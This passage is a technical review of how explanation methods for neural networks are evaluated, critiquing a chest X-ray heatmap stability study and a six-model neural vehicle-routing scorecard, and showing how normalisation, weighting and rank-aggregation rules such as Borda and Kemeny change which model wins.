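Even the ranking of models by stability can depend on the explanation method. In the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting argue that a claim about stability means little unless it names the method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning its deeper layers. They kept only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, so that corrected mistakes couldn't account for changes in the heatmaps.

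The heatmaps came from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each image location separately, while Grad-CAM++ pools information across locations. Overlap is the area that both heatmaps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights, and correlation compares their values point by point.

| | LayerCAM: overlap | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: overlap | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
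|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

Elangovan and Ting base their argument on overlap. By that measure, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++, although all three networks perform the task almost equally well. ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. But a developer could still make InceptionV3 look more or less stable than DenseNet201 by choosing the method, which is why they want regulatory submissions to name it.

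Judging by their own figures, naming the method isn't enough. Under either method, ranking the networks by correlation gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by overlap, and ResNet50V2 goes from last to first. One possible reason is that overlap counts every point above a fifth of the heatmap's range, so two heatmaps that each cover most of the X-ray will overlap heavily even if their peaks are in different places.

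The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of random seeds. Fine-tuning is supposed to change what a network relies on, and all three networks improved between the two stages, so changes in the heatmaps may reflect what the networks learned.

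## What did one complete scorecard show about six routing models?

Afifi's study of delivery-route planners is useful for examining trade-offs among the criteria because it applies them all to the same six models and also reports route quality. UNIMP/RECOURSE scored best in five of the eight columns in the study's heatmap. But it also produced the costliest routes of the six models, and its retrained copies least often identified the same constraint as most important.

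### Six models for one delivery problem

In a vehicle routing problem, vehicles leave a depot, serve every customer once and return, and the goal is to minimize total travel cost. Real deliveries have extra rules. *RouteFinder* (2024), which trains a single model for 48 combinations of such rules, describes the usual ones: vehicles have a fixed capacity, service must begin within a customer's time window, routes have a maximum length, some customers have goods to pick up, and vehicles on "open" routes don't have to return. Neural planners build a route one stop at a time. An encoder turns the depot and customers into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses those lists to choose the next stop.

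Afifi combined three encoders with two decoders. ATT, the baseline encoder, is a standard attention network. UNIMP is a graph network based on the design in *Masked Label Prediction* (2020). It computes attention along the connections between points and uses information about each connection. UNIMPMOE adds a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends different inputs through different subnetworks.

The HARD-MASK decoder removes every stop that would break a rule before the model chooses. The RECOURSE decoder removes only customers the vehicle has already visited. During training, the model may then choose a forbidden stop, but it incurs a penalty called the recourse cost. The term comes from routing research, where recourse is a corrective action, such as the extra trip to the depot that *On vehicle routing problems with stochastic demands* (2025) prescribes when demand exceeds a vehicle's capacity.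 It is unrelated to the recourse that a refused loan applicant might want.

According to Afifi, the decoders "differ only in how feasibility is delivered". But Afifi describes RECOURSE as also receiving running figures for remaining capacity, spare time and recourse cost, and mentions no such inputs for HARD-MASK. If HARD-MASK lacks them, a difference between the decoders could come from the extra inputs rather than the training.

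Afifi used gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to explain each of the six models on 128 problem instances with 50 customers each, and ran every combination of encoder, decoder and method with three seeds. To measure stability, Afifi compared all six pairs among four separately trained copies of each model.

The study also examines the encoders separately, using probes, simple linear models trained to predict a fact about the instance from the encoder's output. Probes on the graph encoders predicted almost perfectly whether routes were open, with F1 scores (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 for ATT. The graph encoders lost this advantage for derived concepts, such as how clustered the customers are, and for predicting whether two customers would share a route. UNIMPMOE scored worse than UNIMP when the information had to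 lie along a single direction in the encoder's output, but nearly as well when several directions could be combined. The heatmap doesn't include any of these results, since it rates explanations of the decoder's choices.

### The main scores

The table shows the deletion results alongside route cost and agreement between seeds, both of which the heatmap omits. Route cost is the average percentage above the best known solutions for 16 variants of the problem. The explanation scores are for gradients.

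| Model | Route cost above best known | flip@1 | Drop in log-probability, top 1 | Drop in log-probability, top 3 | Seeds agree on dominant constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT / HARD-MASK | 1.82% | 0.471 | 6.37 | 4.56 | 0.985 |
| ATT / RECOURSE | 2.87% | 0.474 | 6.00 | 3.62 | 0.948 |
| UNIMP / HARD-MASK | 1.54% | 0.468 | 7.28 | 5.29 | 0.808 |
| UNIMP / RECOURSE | 2.91% | 0.518 | 8.01 | 5.40 | 0.627 |
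| UNIMPMOE / HARD-MASK | 1.39% | 0.463 | 7.15 | 5.27 | 0.894 |
| UNIMPMOE / RECOURSE | 2.78% | 0.487 | 7.41 | 4.93 | 0.631 |

Perturbing the top-ranked customer changed the next stop about half the time in every model. UNIMP/RECOURSE scores best on all the deletion measures, but it beats the next model by only 3 points on flip@1, and the tables give no margins of error. Without a comparison with perturbing a random customer, we also can't tell how much of the 50% is due to the attribution. If the top-ranked customer is often the chosen stop itself, many of the flips would be trivial.

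In all six models, perturbing the top three customers lowers the chosen stop's log-probability less than perturbing the top one alone, even though the three include that one. Afifi doesn't discuss this. A likely reason is that the study ranks customers by the absolute size of their attributions, so a strong rival for the next stop can rank near the top. Perturbing that rival makes the chosen stop more probable, which cancels part of the drop. If so, the top three can include customers that count against the chosen stop as well as customers that support it.

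### Trained against random weights

The sanity ratio here is the trained flip rate divided by the random flip rate. It is about 1.7 for ATT, 4.2 for UNIMP and 3.5 for UNIMPMOE. Afifi concludes that part of ATT's attribution pattern comes from its architecture and not from what it learned.

The trained models hardly differ, though. Their flip rates are 0.47, 0.49 and 0.47, so almost all of the gap comes from the random copies, at 0.27, 0.12 and 0.14. In ATT's random copy, perturbing the top customer changed 27% of the decisions but lowered the log-probability of the original choice by an average of only 0.01. This suggests many near-ties, where a tiny change can alter the decision, although large rises and falls could also cancel out in the average. In the trained ATT models, the average drop was 6.18. The effect of the highlighted customers on log-probability therefore depends on training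 about as clearly for ATT as for the graph encoders, so the ratios are a poor basis for ranking the three encoders.

### Counterfactuals and the widened choice test

UNIMP/RECOURSE had the highest counterfactual rate, at 49% of steps, compared with 32% for the model with the lowest rate. Part of its lead may be because it had the feasible alternative that the search needs more often than UNIMP/HARD-MASK did, at 86% of steps compared with 75%.

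Most of the counterfactuals switch the decision from one permitted stop to another. A rarer type, which Afifi calls "make-feasible", makes a forbidden stop permitted, for example by extending the time window of a customer the truck would reach too late. This type occurred at 3 to 6% of steps under RECOURSE and never under HARD-MASK.

The mask itself could explain HARD-MASK's zero rate of make-feasible changes, since it hides every forbidden stop and leaves the search nothing to repair. To test this, Afifi kept the trained HARD-MASK models' weights unchanged but let the search pick its rival from all unvisited customers, including forbidden ones, as it does for RECOURSE. If the mask alone had caused the zero, make-feasible changes should then have appeared. The rate stayed at zero for all three encoders, and Afifi attributes the difference to training.

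This rules out one simple explanation, but it supports less than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract describes the HARD-MASK models as failing "even when fed infeasible alternatives externally". But in the results, the runner-up was almost always a permitted stop even after the pool was widened, so the search seldom had a forbidden one to work on. The share of steps with an alternative also rose for ATT and UNIMPMOE after the widening, but for UNIMP it fell from 0.75 to 0.72, below the 0.86 of its RECOURSE version. This drop is unexplained, since adding candidates shouldn't reduce the number of steps that have an alternative.

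Whether a stop is permissible also depends on the delivery problem and the route so far, not on the model's preferences. If a truck would arrive at 7 and the customer closes at 6, extending the window by an hour makes the stop permissible under either decoder. A better test would give the search the highest-scoring *forbidden* customer each time and then look for a repair, and it would probably find many for HARD-MASK.

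In the experiment, RECOURSE models sometimes rank a forbidden stop second, while HARD-MASK models almost never do. Afifi interprets this as a sign that RECOURSE models represent infeasibility usefully. That may be right, and a dispatcher might well like to hear "we would have gone there next if they closed an hour later". But the models could also rank impossible stops highly because they are worse at recognising them, and the make-feasible rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

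### Equal faithfulness, different reasons

The three attribution methods, despite their nearly equal flip rates, gave different answers about which family of inputs mattered most:

| Method | Largest family for ATT | Largest family for the graph encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Capacity and demand (about 60%) | Geometry |
| Integrated gradients | Time windows (over 40%) | Geometry (over 50%) |

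DeepLIFT gave its largest share to a group labelled "other", which contains the decoder's running state. However, all three methods gave this group a larger share under RECOURSE, by 7 to 11 percentage points with gradients and integrated gradients and by about 20 points with DeepLIFT.

Equal faithfulness and different reasons are compatible because the deletion test and the family ranking add up the same attributions in different directions. To rank customers, Afifi adds up each customer's attributions over all its features. To rank families, the study adds up each feature over all the customers. Take two customers, two features and two invented methods:

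| | Method 1: demand | Method 1: time window | Method 2: demand | Method 2: time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Customer B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Family total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both methods give customer A a total of 0.7 and customer B 0.3. The deletion test perturbs customer A in both cases and gets the same result, so it rates the methods as equally faithful. Method 1 identifies demand as the cause and method 2 identifies time windows, but the test can't show which is right. Finding out would require perturbing all the time windows while leaving demand unchanged, then doing the reverse.

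Afifi treats the disagreement as a reason to score faithfulness and concentration separately. A concentration score ignores which input got which share, so it would give the two invented methods the same score.

The units of the inputs may explain some of the disagreement. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours makes the gradient with respect to time 60 times smaller, which shrinks the share of a gradient attribution that goes to time windows. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each feature's value and its baseline, so the change of units cancels out.

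The number of inputs in each family matters too. Afifi's *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (2026), a paper from two months earlier, points out that a time window takes two numbers per customer, so that family's summed attributions are more likely to be large even when another constraint limits the route. It proposes multiplying each family's total by its shadow price, roughly how much the best achievable cost would improve if the constraint were loosened a little. To test this, the paper searched for the smallest input change that altered the decision while keeping the problem solvable, and used the family that changed most as the reference. For routing with capacities and time windows, gradient × input matched the reference in 75.0% of 344 cases and the corrected version in 96.5%. For a problem about collecting prizes on a limited travel budget, the figures were 35.2% and 77.2%.

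These results are good evidence that uncorrected family totals can mislead, but weaker evidence that the correction finds the true reason, because the reference hardly varies. Location was the leading family for the routing problem in every version of the analysis, so a method that always answered "location" might also have scored well.

### What the wins cost

The excess cost over the best known solutions was between 1.05 and 1.39 percentage points higher for RECOURSE routes than for HARD-MASK routes from the same encoder. Afifi calls this a bounded price for better explanations. For UNIMPMOE, however, the excess doubled, and all three RECOURSE models did worse than OR-Tools, a conventional solver that averaged 1.94%. A freight company would want very useful explanations in exchange for these worse routes.

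Dropping the mask needn't make routes worse. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, found that it raised the excess cost only from 0.86% to 0.92% on a problem with just a capacity limit. On one that combined capacity, pickups, length limits and time windows, it lowered the excess from 9.17% to 2.31%, because strict masking had removed over 60% of the stops and left the model too little to learn from. But 2.6% of the solutions found without the mask broke a constraint. Afifi gives no such figure for RECOURSE, which makes the route costs hard to compare, since a route that ignores a closing time can have a lower cost than any legal one.

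The last column of the main table shows the loss in stability. Copies of the graph encoders agreed on the dominant family 81 to 89% of the time under HARD-MASK but only about 63% under RECOURSE. Afifi attributes this to RECOURSE models spreading their decisions over the running state, so that no single family is clearly ahead.

Even 63% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only four families. Two copies that independently named geometry for three quarters of their decisions and time windows for the rest would agree 62.5% of the time. The copies agreed on the top-ranked *customer* about 50% of the time in all six models, which Afifi describes as much less reproducible, but random picks from 50 customers would agree only 2% of the time. ATT's 95 to 99% agreement on the family may not be a strength either, since even an edge detector is perfectly stable.

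### Missing from the heatmap

In the heatmap, each cell's colour shows the model's rank within that column, and the number is its raw score. Besides UNIMP/RECOURSE's five wins, Afifi points out that ATT/HARD-MASK had none and that the RECOURSE rows look better almost throughout.

It is unclear which criteria those eight columns represent. The text says faithfulness, concentration, sanity and actionability, while the caption has contrast in place of concentration. No table in the paper reports a concentration value, although the method section defines two concentration scores. Stability is in a separate table because it compares several copies of a model, where the other columns rate one copy at a time. That is a reasonable way to organise the results, but it removes a column that would have counted against the winner. UNIMP/RECOURSE comes last of the six on agreement about the dominant family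 and last on route cost. ATT/HARD-MASK, with no wins, comes first on agreement. (The next section recalculates the ranking.)

Afifi repeated part of the analysis with 100 customers. The graph encoders again had larger drops in log-probability, and make-feasible changes again appeared at 3% of steps for RECOURSE and at none for HARD-MASK. This suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to 50 customers, but the check used only one seed per model, so variation across seeds wasn't measured.

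Explaining one stop at a time may also miss how a planner works. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* that two well-known attention-based planners each followed a fixed geometric pattern. One swept anti-clockwise from its starting point and the other clockwise, moving back and forth between the edge of the map and its interior. ATT is also an attention model, though nobody has checked it for such a pattern. If it has one, an attribution that highlights a nearby customer's demand would leave out much of the reason the truck went there.

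No dispatcher took part in the study, and no one has yet surveyed people about explanations of the six routing models, so the actionability scores rest entirely on the search. An, Baier and colleagues (2024) surveyed 82 people about a different kind of explanation in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*. Their system uses ordinary sentences to answer questions about a public-transport planner, such as how likely a passenger is to arrive late or why another vehicle wasn't chosen. Respondents rated it above two alternatives for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability. These ratings are opinions, and the fraud-review experiment found that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

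## How do normalisation and weighting change the winner?

Afifi's heatmap has no overall total, so a reader has to combine the columns to name the best of the six planners, and the winner depends on the method used. "Normalisation" here can mean rescaling an attribution before scoring it, rescaling a metric so that different models are comparable, or rescaling whole columns so that they can be added sensibly. Each can change a ranking, for different reasons.

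### Rescaling an attribution

The usual way to normalise attributions is to take their absolute values and divide each by the total, so that they add up to 1. The Quantus guidelines list the normalisation function and the choice between signed and unsigned attributions among the settings that usually influence results significantly.

Dropping the signs changes which features count as important. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three contributions, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, and the attribution gives exactly those numbers. The top two features by signed value are the first and third, and deleting them lowers the output by 0.7. The top two by absolute value are the first and second, and deleting them lowers it by only 0.1. The unsigned ranking correctly identifies the features with the largest effects in either direction, but it scores worse on a test that rewards only decreases in output.

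The order of the steps can also change the ranking. Afifi takes absolute values before adding up each customer's features, so a customer with attributions of 0.5 and −0.4 scores 0.9 and outranks a customer with a single attribution of 0.3. Adding first would give the first customer 0.1 and reverse the ranking.

Dividing attributions by their total does not change the result of a deletion test, but it can worsen an infidelity score. For the model $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1, the attribution (0.6, 0.3) has a perfect infidelity of 0. Rescaling it to (0.67, 0.33) raises the infidelity above 0, although the rescaled attribution describes the model's relative reliance on the two features just as well. The total should be the sum of absolute values, because dividing (0.5, −0.4) by its signed sum of 0.1 gives (5, −4).

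### Rescaling a metric for each model

A perfect explanation of one model can score worse than a perfect explanation of another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this for AOPC, the average drop in a model's output as inputs are deleted in the order the explanation ranks them. The paper uses four small models, each with four on–off inputs, that output 1 when all the inputs are on. Trying every order of deletion gives the lowest and highest scores any explanation of each model could get.

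| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first model, the best order removes the features with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn. The output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four steps, which averages 0.75. The second model gets 0.90 because most of its output depends on one feature. Models that rely on few features therefore score higher, though Edin and colleagues think an evaluator should measure that reliance separately. Interactions between features also affect the maximum score. The "or" model has a low maximum because removing one of two interchangeable features doesn't change the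 output, while the "and" model loses 0.7 at the first step.

Their remedy, NAOPC, places each score between the limits for that model and that input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The best possible order now scores 1 for every model. Ordinary sentences have too many orders to try, so a faster version builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five was enough for most of the datasets, but models trained on one news dataset needed 1,000. With five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

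Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, one model's upper limit was around 0.3 and another's was around 0.8, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. The table compares rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The researchers measured sufficiency by removing the lowest-ranked words first, instead of keeping only a rationale, so a small drop is good.

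| Dataset (longer texts) | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods, though sufficiency on SNLI was an exception. On AG-News, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after normalisation had little in common. For a single text and model, normalisation applies the same subtraction and division to every method's score, so it can't reorder the methods. Their ranking can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalisation gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together.

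This is strong evidence against comparing raw AOPC scores across models, as Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues had done. But the models' limits don't explain every difference between them. On Yelp, the best attribution method still got a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. NAOPC also has the same problems as deletion, since its upper limit is the score from the masking order that damages the output most, on inputs the model may not have been trained on. And when the upper and lower limits are close, dividing by the gap between them magnifies noise. With limits of 0.30 and 0.32, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes 0.5.

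Edin and colleagues suspect that flip rates have the same weakness, because a model that relies on fewer features needs fewer deletions to change its answer. If so, part of UNIMP/RECOURSE's lead on flip@1 may reflect a higher maximum possible flip rate rather than a better explanation. An evaluator could find this maximum for a single deletion fairly easily by perturbing each of the 50 customers in turn and recording how often at least one of them changes the decision. The same runs would give the largest possible drop in log-probability.

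### Three columns and four totals

Columns must be on a common scale before they can be added together. This illustration uses three columns from Afifi's results: flip@1; the share of steps at which the planner has a feasible alternative; and how often retrained copies agree on the dominant constraint family. A higher value is treated as better in all three. Their sum is not Afifi's own total, and a different selection of columns could give a different winner.

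| Model | flip@1 | Alternative rate | Seed agreement | Raw mean | Min-max mean | z-score mean | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT / HARD-MASK | 0.471 | 0.74 | 0.985 | 0.732 | 0.382 | −0.16 | 10 |
| ATT / RECOURSE | 0.474 | 0.81 | 0.948 | 0.744 | 0.560 | 0.34 | 13 |
| UNIMP / HARD-MASK | 0.468 | 0.75 | 0.808 | 0.675 | 0.227 | −0.55 | 7 |
| UNIMP / RECOURSE | 0.518 | 0.86 | 0.627 | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 13 |
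| UNIMPMOE / HARD-MASK | 0.463 | 0.76 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 0.304 | −0.36 | 8 |
| UNIMPMOE / RECOURSE | 0.487 | 0.83 | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.399 | −0.02 | 12 |

ATT/RECOURSE has the highest raw mean, at (0.474 + 0.81 + 0.948) / 3 = 0.744, and UNIMP/RECOURSE ranks fifth. A raw mean counts a gain of 0.01 equally in every column, but seed agreement varies by 0.358 across the six planners and flip@1 by only 0.055, so seed agreement largely determines the ranking. Ranking by seed agreement alone gives the same order, except that the top two planners swap places, as do the bottom two.

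**Min-max scaling** sets the worst value in each column to 0 and the best to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, builds its leaderboard this way, first reversing the sign of any metric where lower is better. By this method, UNIMP/RECOURSE, which is best in two columns and worst in the third, gets (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.667. ATT/RECOURSE gets 0.011 / 0.055 = 0.20 for flip@1, 0.07 / 0.12 = 0.58 for alternatives and 0.321 / 0.358 = 0.90 for seed agreement, an average of 0.56. After scaling, 0.01 of flip@1 adds as much to the average as 0.065 of seed agreement, because the planners differ less on flip@1.

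**Z-scores** measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below its column's mean. UNIMP/RECOURSE gets 2.05, 1.54 and −1.32, and ATT/RECOURSE gets −0.33, 0.41 and 0.93. The ranking is the same as under min-max scaling, with UNIMP/RECOURSE first.

**Rank points** give the best planner in a column 6 points, the next 5, and so on down to 1. The two leading planners tie at 13. Ranks don't depend on units or extremes, but they ignore the size of the gaps between planners. On seed agreement, UNIMPMOE/RECOURSE gets one more point than UNIMP/RECOURSE for a lead of 0.004, which could easily be noise. UNIMPMOE/HARD-MASK also gets one more point than UNIMP/HARD-MASK, for a lead of 0.086.

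Removing a planner that wasn't going to win breaks the tie, in either direction:

| Points for flip@1 + alternatives + agreement | ATT / RECOURSE | UNIMP / RECOURSE |
|---|---|---|
| All six planners | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |
| Without UNIMPMOE / RECOURSE | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 |
| Without UNIMP / HARD-MASK | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 |

UNIMPMOE/RECOURSE ranks between the two leaders in all three columns. Dropping it doesn't change either leader's own scores, but it reduces UNIMP/RECOURSE's lead by a point in two columns and ATT/RECOURSE's lead by a point in one. UNIMP/HARD-MASK ranks between them only on seed agreement, so dropping it reduces only ATT/RECOURSE's lead.

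Min-max scaling has a similar weakness because it depends on the highest and lowest values. Adding a seventh planner with a flip@1 of 0.40 and middling values elsewhere would raise ATT/RECOURSE's scaled flip@1 from 0.20 to 0.074 / 0.118 = 0.63, although its raw value would still be 0.474. Its average would rise to 0.70, overtaking UNIMP/RECOURSE, which would stay at 0.667. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, warns that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks" in this way.

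### Why no ranking rule avoids every problem

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend combining ranks when the metrics of a language benchmark have different scales. In their toy example, three systems have scores on six tasks, and lower scores are better. System A has the best total, 16.72 against 20.23 for C, because it does best on a task with scores of 10 to 15. C is best on three of the six tasks and wins when ranks are combined.

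The choice between combining ranks and averaging scores mattered less on real leaderboards. Both methods gave the same top system for each of GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language tasks, and their full rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. But the system that was third on XTREME by mean score was sixth by ranks. When Colombo and colleagues dropped tasks at random, the rank-based orders changed less than the mean-based ones.

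Colombo and colleagues use rank points, known in voting theory as the Borda count, to approximate their ideal, the Kemeny consensus. This is the order that contradicts the individual rankings in the fewest pairwise comparisons. It takes too long to compute when there are many systems, but six planners have only 720 possible orders, so all of them can be checked. The best order contradicts the three columns in 13 of 45 comparisons. It puts UNIMP/RECOURSE first and UNIMPMOE/RECOURSE second. ATT/RECOURSE, which ties for first place on rank points, comes third.

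Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, explains why switching to yet another rank-based rule won't solve the problem. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to scorecards by treating each metric as a voter that ranks the models. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
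- **Social ordering:** the result is always a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every metric ranks A above B, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single metric always decides the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.

Rank points satisfy all of them except independence, as the dropped planners show. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if most metrics do, satisfies independence but can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle when comparing models on a set of formal logic questions by accuracy, response time and answer length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

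Gordienko and colleagues propose relaxing universal domain, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. In their data, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking every time with three accuracy metrics, but only 81% of the time with a mix of one accuracy metric, time and length. An explanation scorecard is more like the mix, since its columns are supposed to measure different things. They recommend checking for cycles directly if the metrics don't fit one of several orderly patterns.

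The three routing columns pass that check. UNIMP/RECOURSE beats each of the other five planners by two columns to one, and adding or removing another planner can't change those pairwise results. The majority order is also the Kemeny order. But flip@1 and the alternative rate rank the same three planners at the top in the same order, so they outvote seed agreement on every comparison involving UNIMP/RECOURSE. The majority result is therefore convincing only if there is good reason to count these two columns as separate votes.

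*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use ranks alone. It doesn't cover averages of scores, which also use the distances between them. A raw mean satisfies a form of independence, since a planner's mean doesn't depend on which others are in the table. But a column with widely spread scores can nearly determine the ranking by itself, as seed agreement does here, which makes it close to a dictator in Arrow's sense. Min-max scaling and z-scores reduce that influence but make each planner's score depend on the others again.

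### Arithmetic and geometric means

Averaging also lets a strength in one column make up for a weakness in another. When route cost is added as a fourth column, UNIMP/RECOURSE ranks worst on it, which leaves the method best in two columns and worst in two. It still comes first under min-max scaling, with 0.50 against 0.48 for UNIMPMOE/HARD-MASK.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that leaderboards, including GLUE and MMLU, usually use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root, penalises low scores more heavily. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines measures of how efficiently AI systems use tokens, reports both means because a value near zero pulls the geometric mean towards zero.

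On the three raw columns, the two means rank all six planners in the same order. After min-max scaling, they disagree completely about UNIMP/RECOURSE. Its zero for seed agreement makes its geometric mean zero, while ATT/RECOURSE has the highest, at 0.47. But a min-max zero only means "worst of this group", and UNIMP/RECOURSE's copies agreed 63% of the time. *The Token Efficiency Index* replaces zeros with a billionth so that the calculation works. Doing the same here would put UNIMP/RECOURSE fourth, but that rank depends on an arbitrary constant. The geometric mean makes more sense for scores where zero means that nothing worked.

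The geometric mean has another advantage when evaluators divide each column by a reference model's score. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), on measuring computer performance, explains that the choice of reference can change a ranking by arithmetic mean but not one by geometric mean, provided every system has the same reference. Dividing the routing columns by ATT/HARD-MASK's values moves UNIMP/RECOURSE from fifth to fourth by arithmetic mean, while dividing them by UNIMP/RECOURSE's own values leaves it fifth. By geometric mean, it is fifth in both cases.

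### Correlated columns and hidden weights

Weighting every metric equally favours the criteria that have the most metrics. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 explanation methods on ten faithfulness metrics, five robustness metrics, three complexity metrics and six plausibility metrics. One average over all 24 would give faithfulness 42% of the weight and complexity 12.5%, because researchers have invented more faithfulness metrics. Ma and colleagues avoid this by averaging the ranks within each criterion and keeping the four results separate. They also report the spread of the ranks, which for integrated gradients on faithfulness had a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 4.1, so its good average includes some poor results.

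In the routing example, flip@1 and the alternative rate have a correlation of 0.86 across the six planners. They may partly measure the same thing, because perturbing a customer can change the next stop only if there is another stop to choose. If an evaluator averages these two columns first and gives the result the same weight as seed agreement, the min-max winner changes to ATT/RECOURSE, which scores 0.64, followed by ATT/HARD-MASK at 0.54 and UNIMP/RECOURSE at 0.50.

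Six planners are too few to establish a correlation, and a correlation wouldn't prove that the columns are redundant, because two different strengths can occur together in the same models. The OECD handbook so allows index builders either to correct for correlation or to keep it as a real feature of what they are measuring. An evaluator has to choose between these options based on what the metrics mean.

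### Testing a ranking by changing the weights

The handbook recommends repeating the calculation with different indicators, normalisation, weights and ways of combining scores. *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 language models on financial tasks using nine metrics, runs most of these checks. It drops each metric in turn, gives equal weight to its two families of metrics (three that software computes and six that a language model judges), and replaces the mean with the median. The median ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.974 with the original. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found its energy rankings similarly stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.986 after dropping any one of seven components.

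The routing ranking fails the same test. These are the min-max winners when one column is missing:

| Column left out | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| flip@1 | ATT / RECOURSE | 0.74 |
| Alternative rate | ATT / HARD-MASK | 0.57 |
| Seed agreement | UNIMP / RECOURSE | 1.00 |

Zhang and Hardt give a reason to expect this contrast. They measured how much model rankings differed between tasks in seven benchmarks, and how far random labels in some tasks could move the overall ranking. Random labels shrink all the gaps between models on a task by the same proportion, which amounts to giving that task less weight. The more the rankings differed between tasks, the further the overall ranking could move, with a correlation of 0.96. They searched for the most disruptive mixture, so their results describe the worst case. Still, a scorecard whose criteria are meant to capture different qualities will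 probably be sensitive to its weights for the same reason.

Dropping a column tests only a weight of zero. To test the weights in between, let seed agreement have weight $w$ and split the rest equally between the other two columns. The min-max totals for the leading planners are then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{UNIMP/RECOURSE} &= 1 - w\\
\text{ATT/RECOURSE} &= 0.39(1-w) + 0.90w\\
\text{ATT/HARD-MASK} &= 0.07(1-w) + w
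\end{aligned}$$

UNIMP/RECOURSE wins while $w$ is below about 0.40, ATT/RECOURSE wins from there to about 0.76, and ATT/HARD-MASK wins above that. With equal weights, $w$ is 0.33, fairly close to the first switch, so an evaluator who thinks reproducible explanations matter slightly more than either of the other qualities would choose a different planner.

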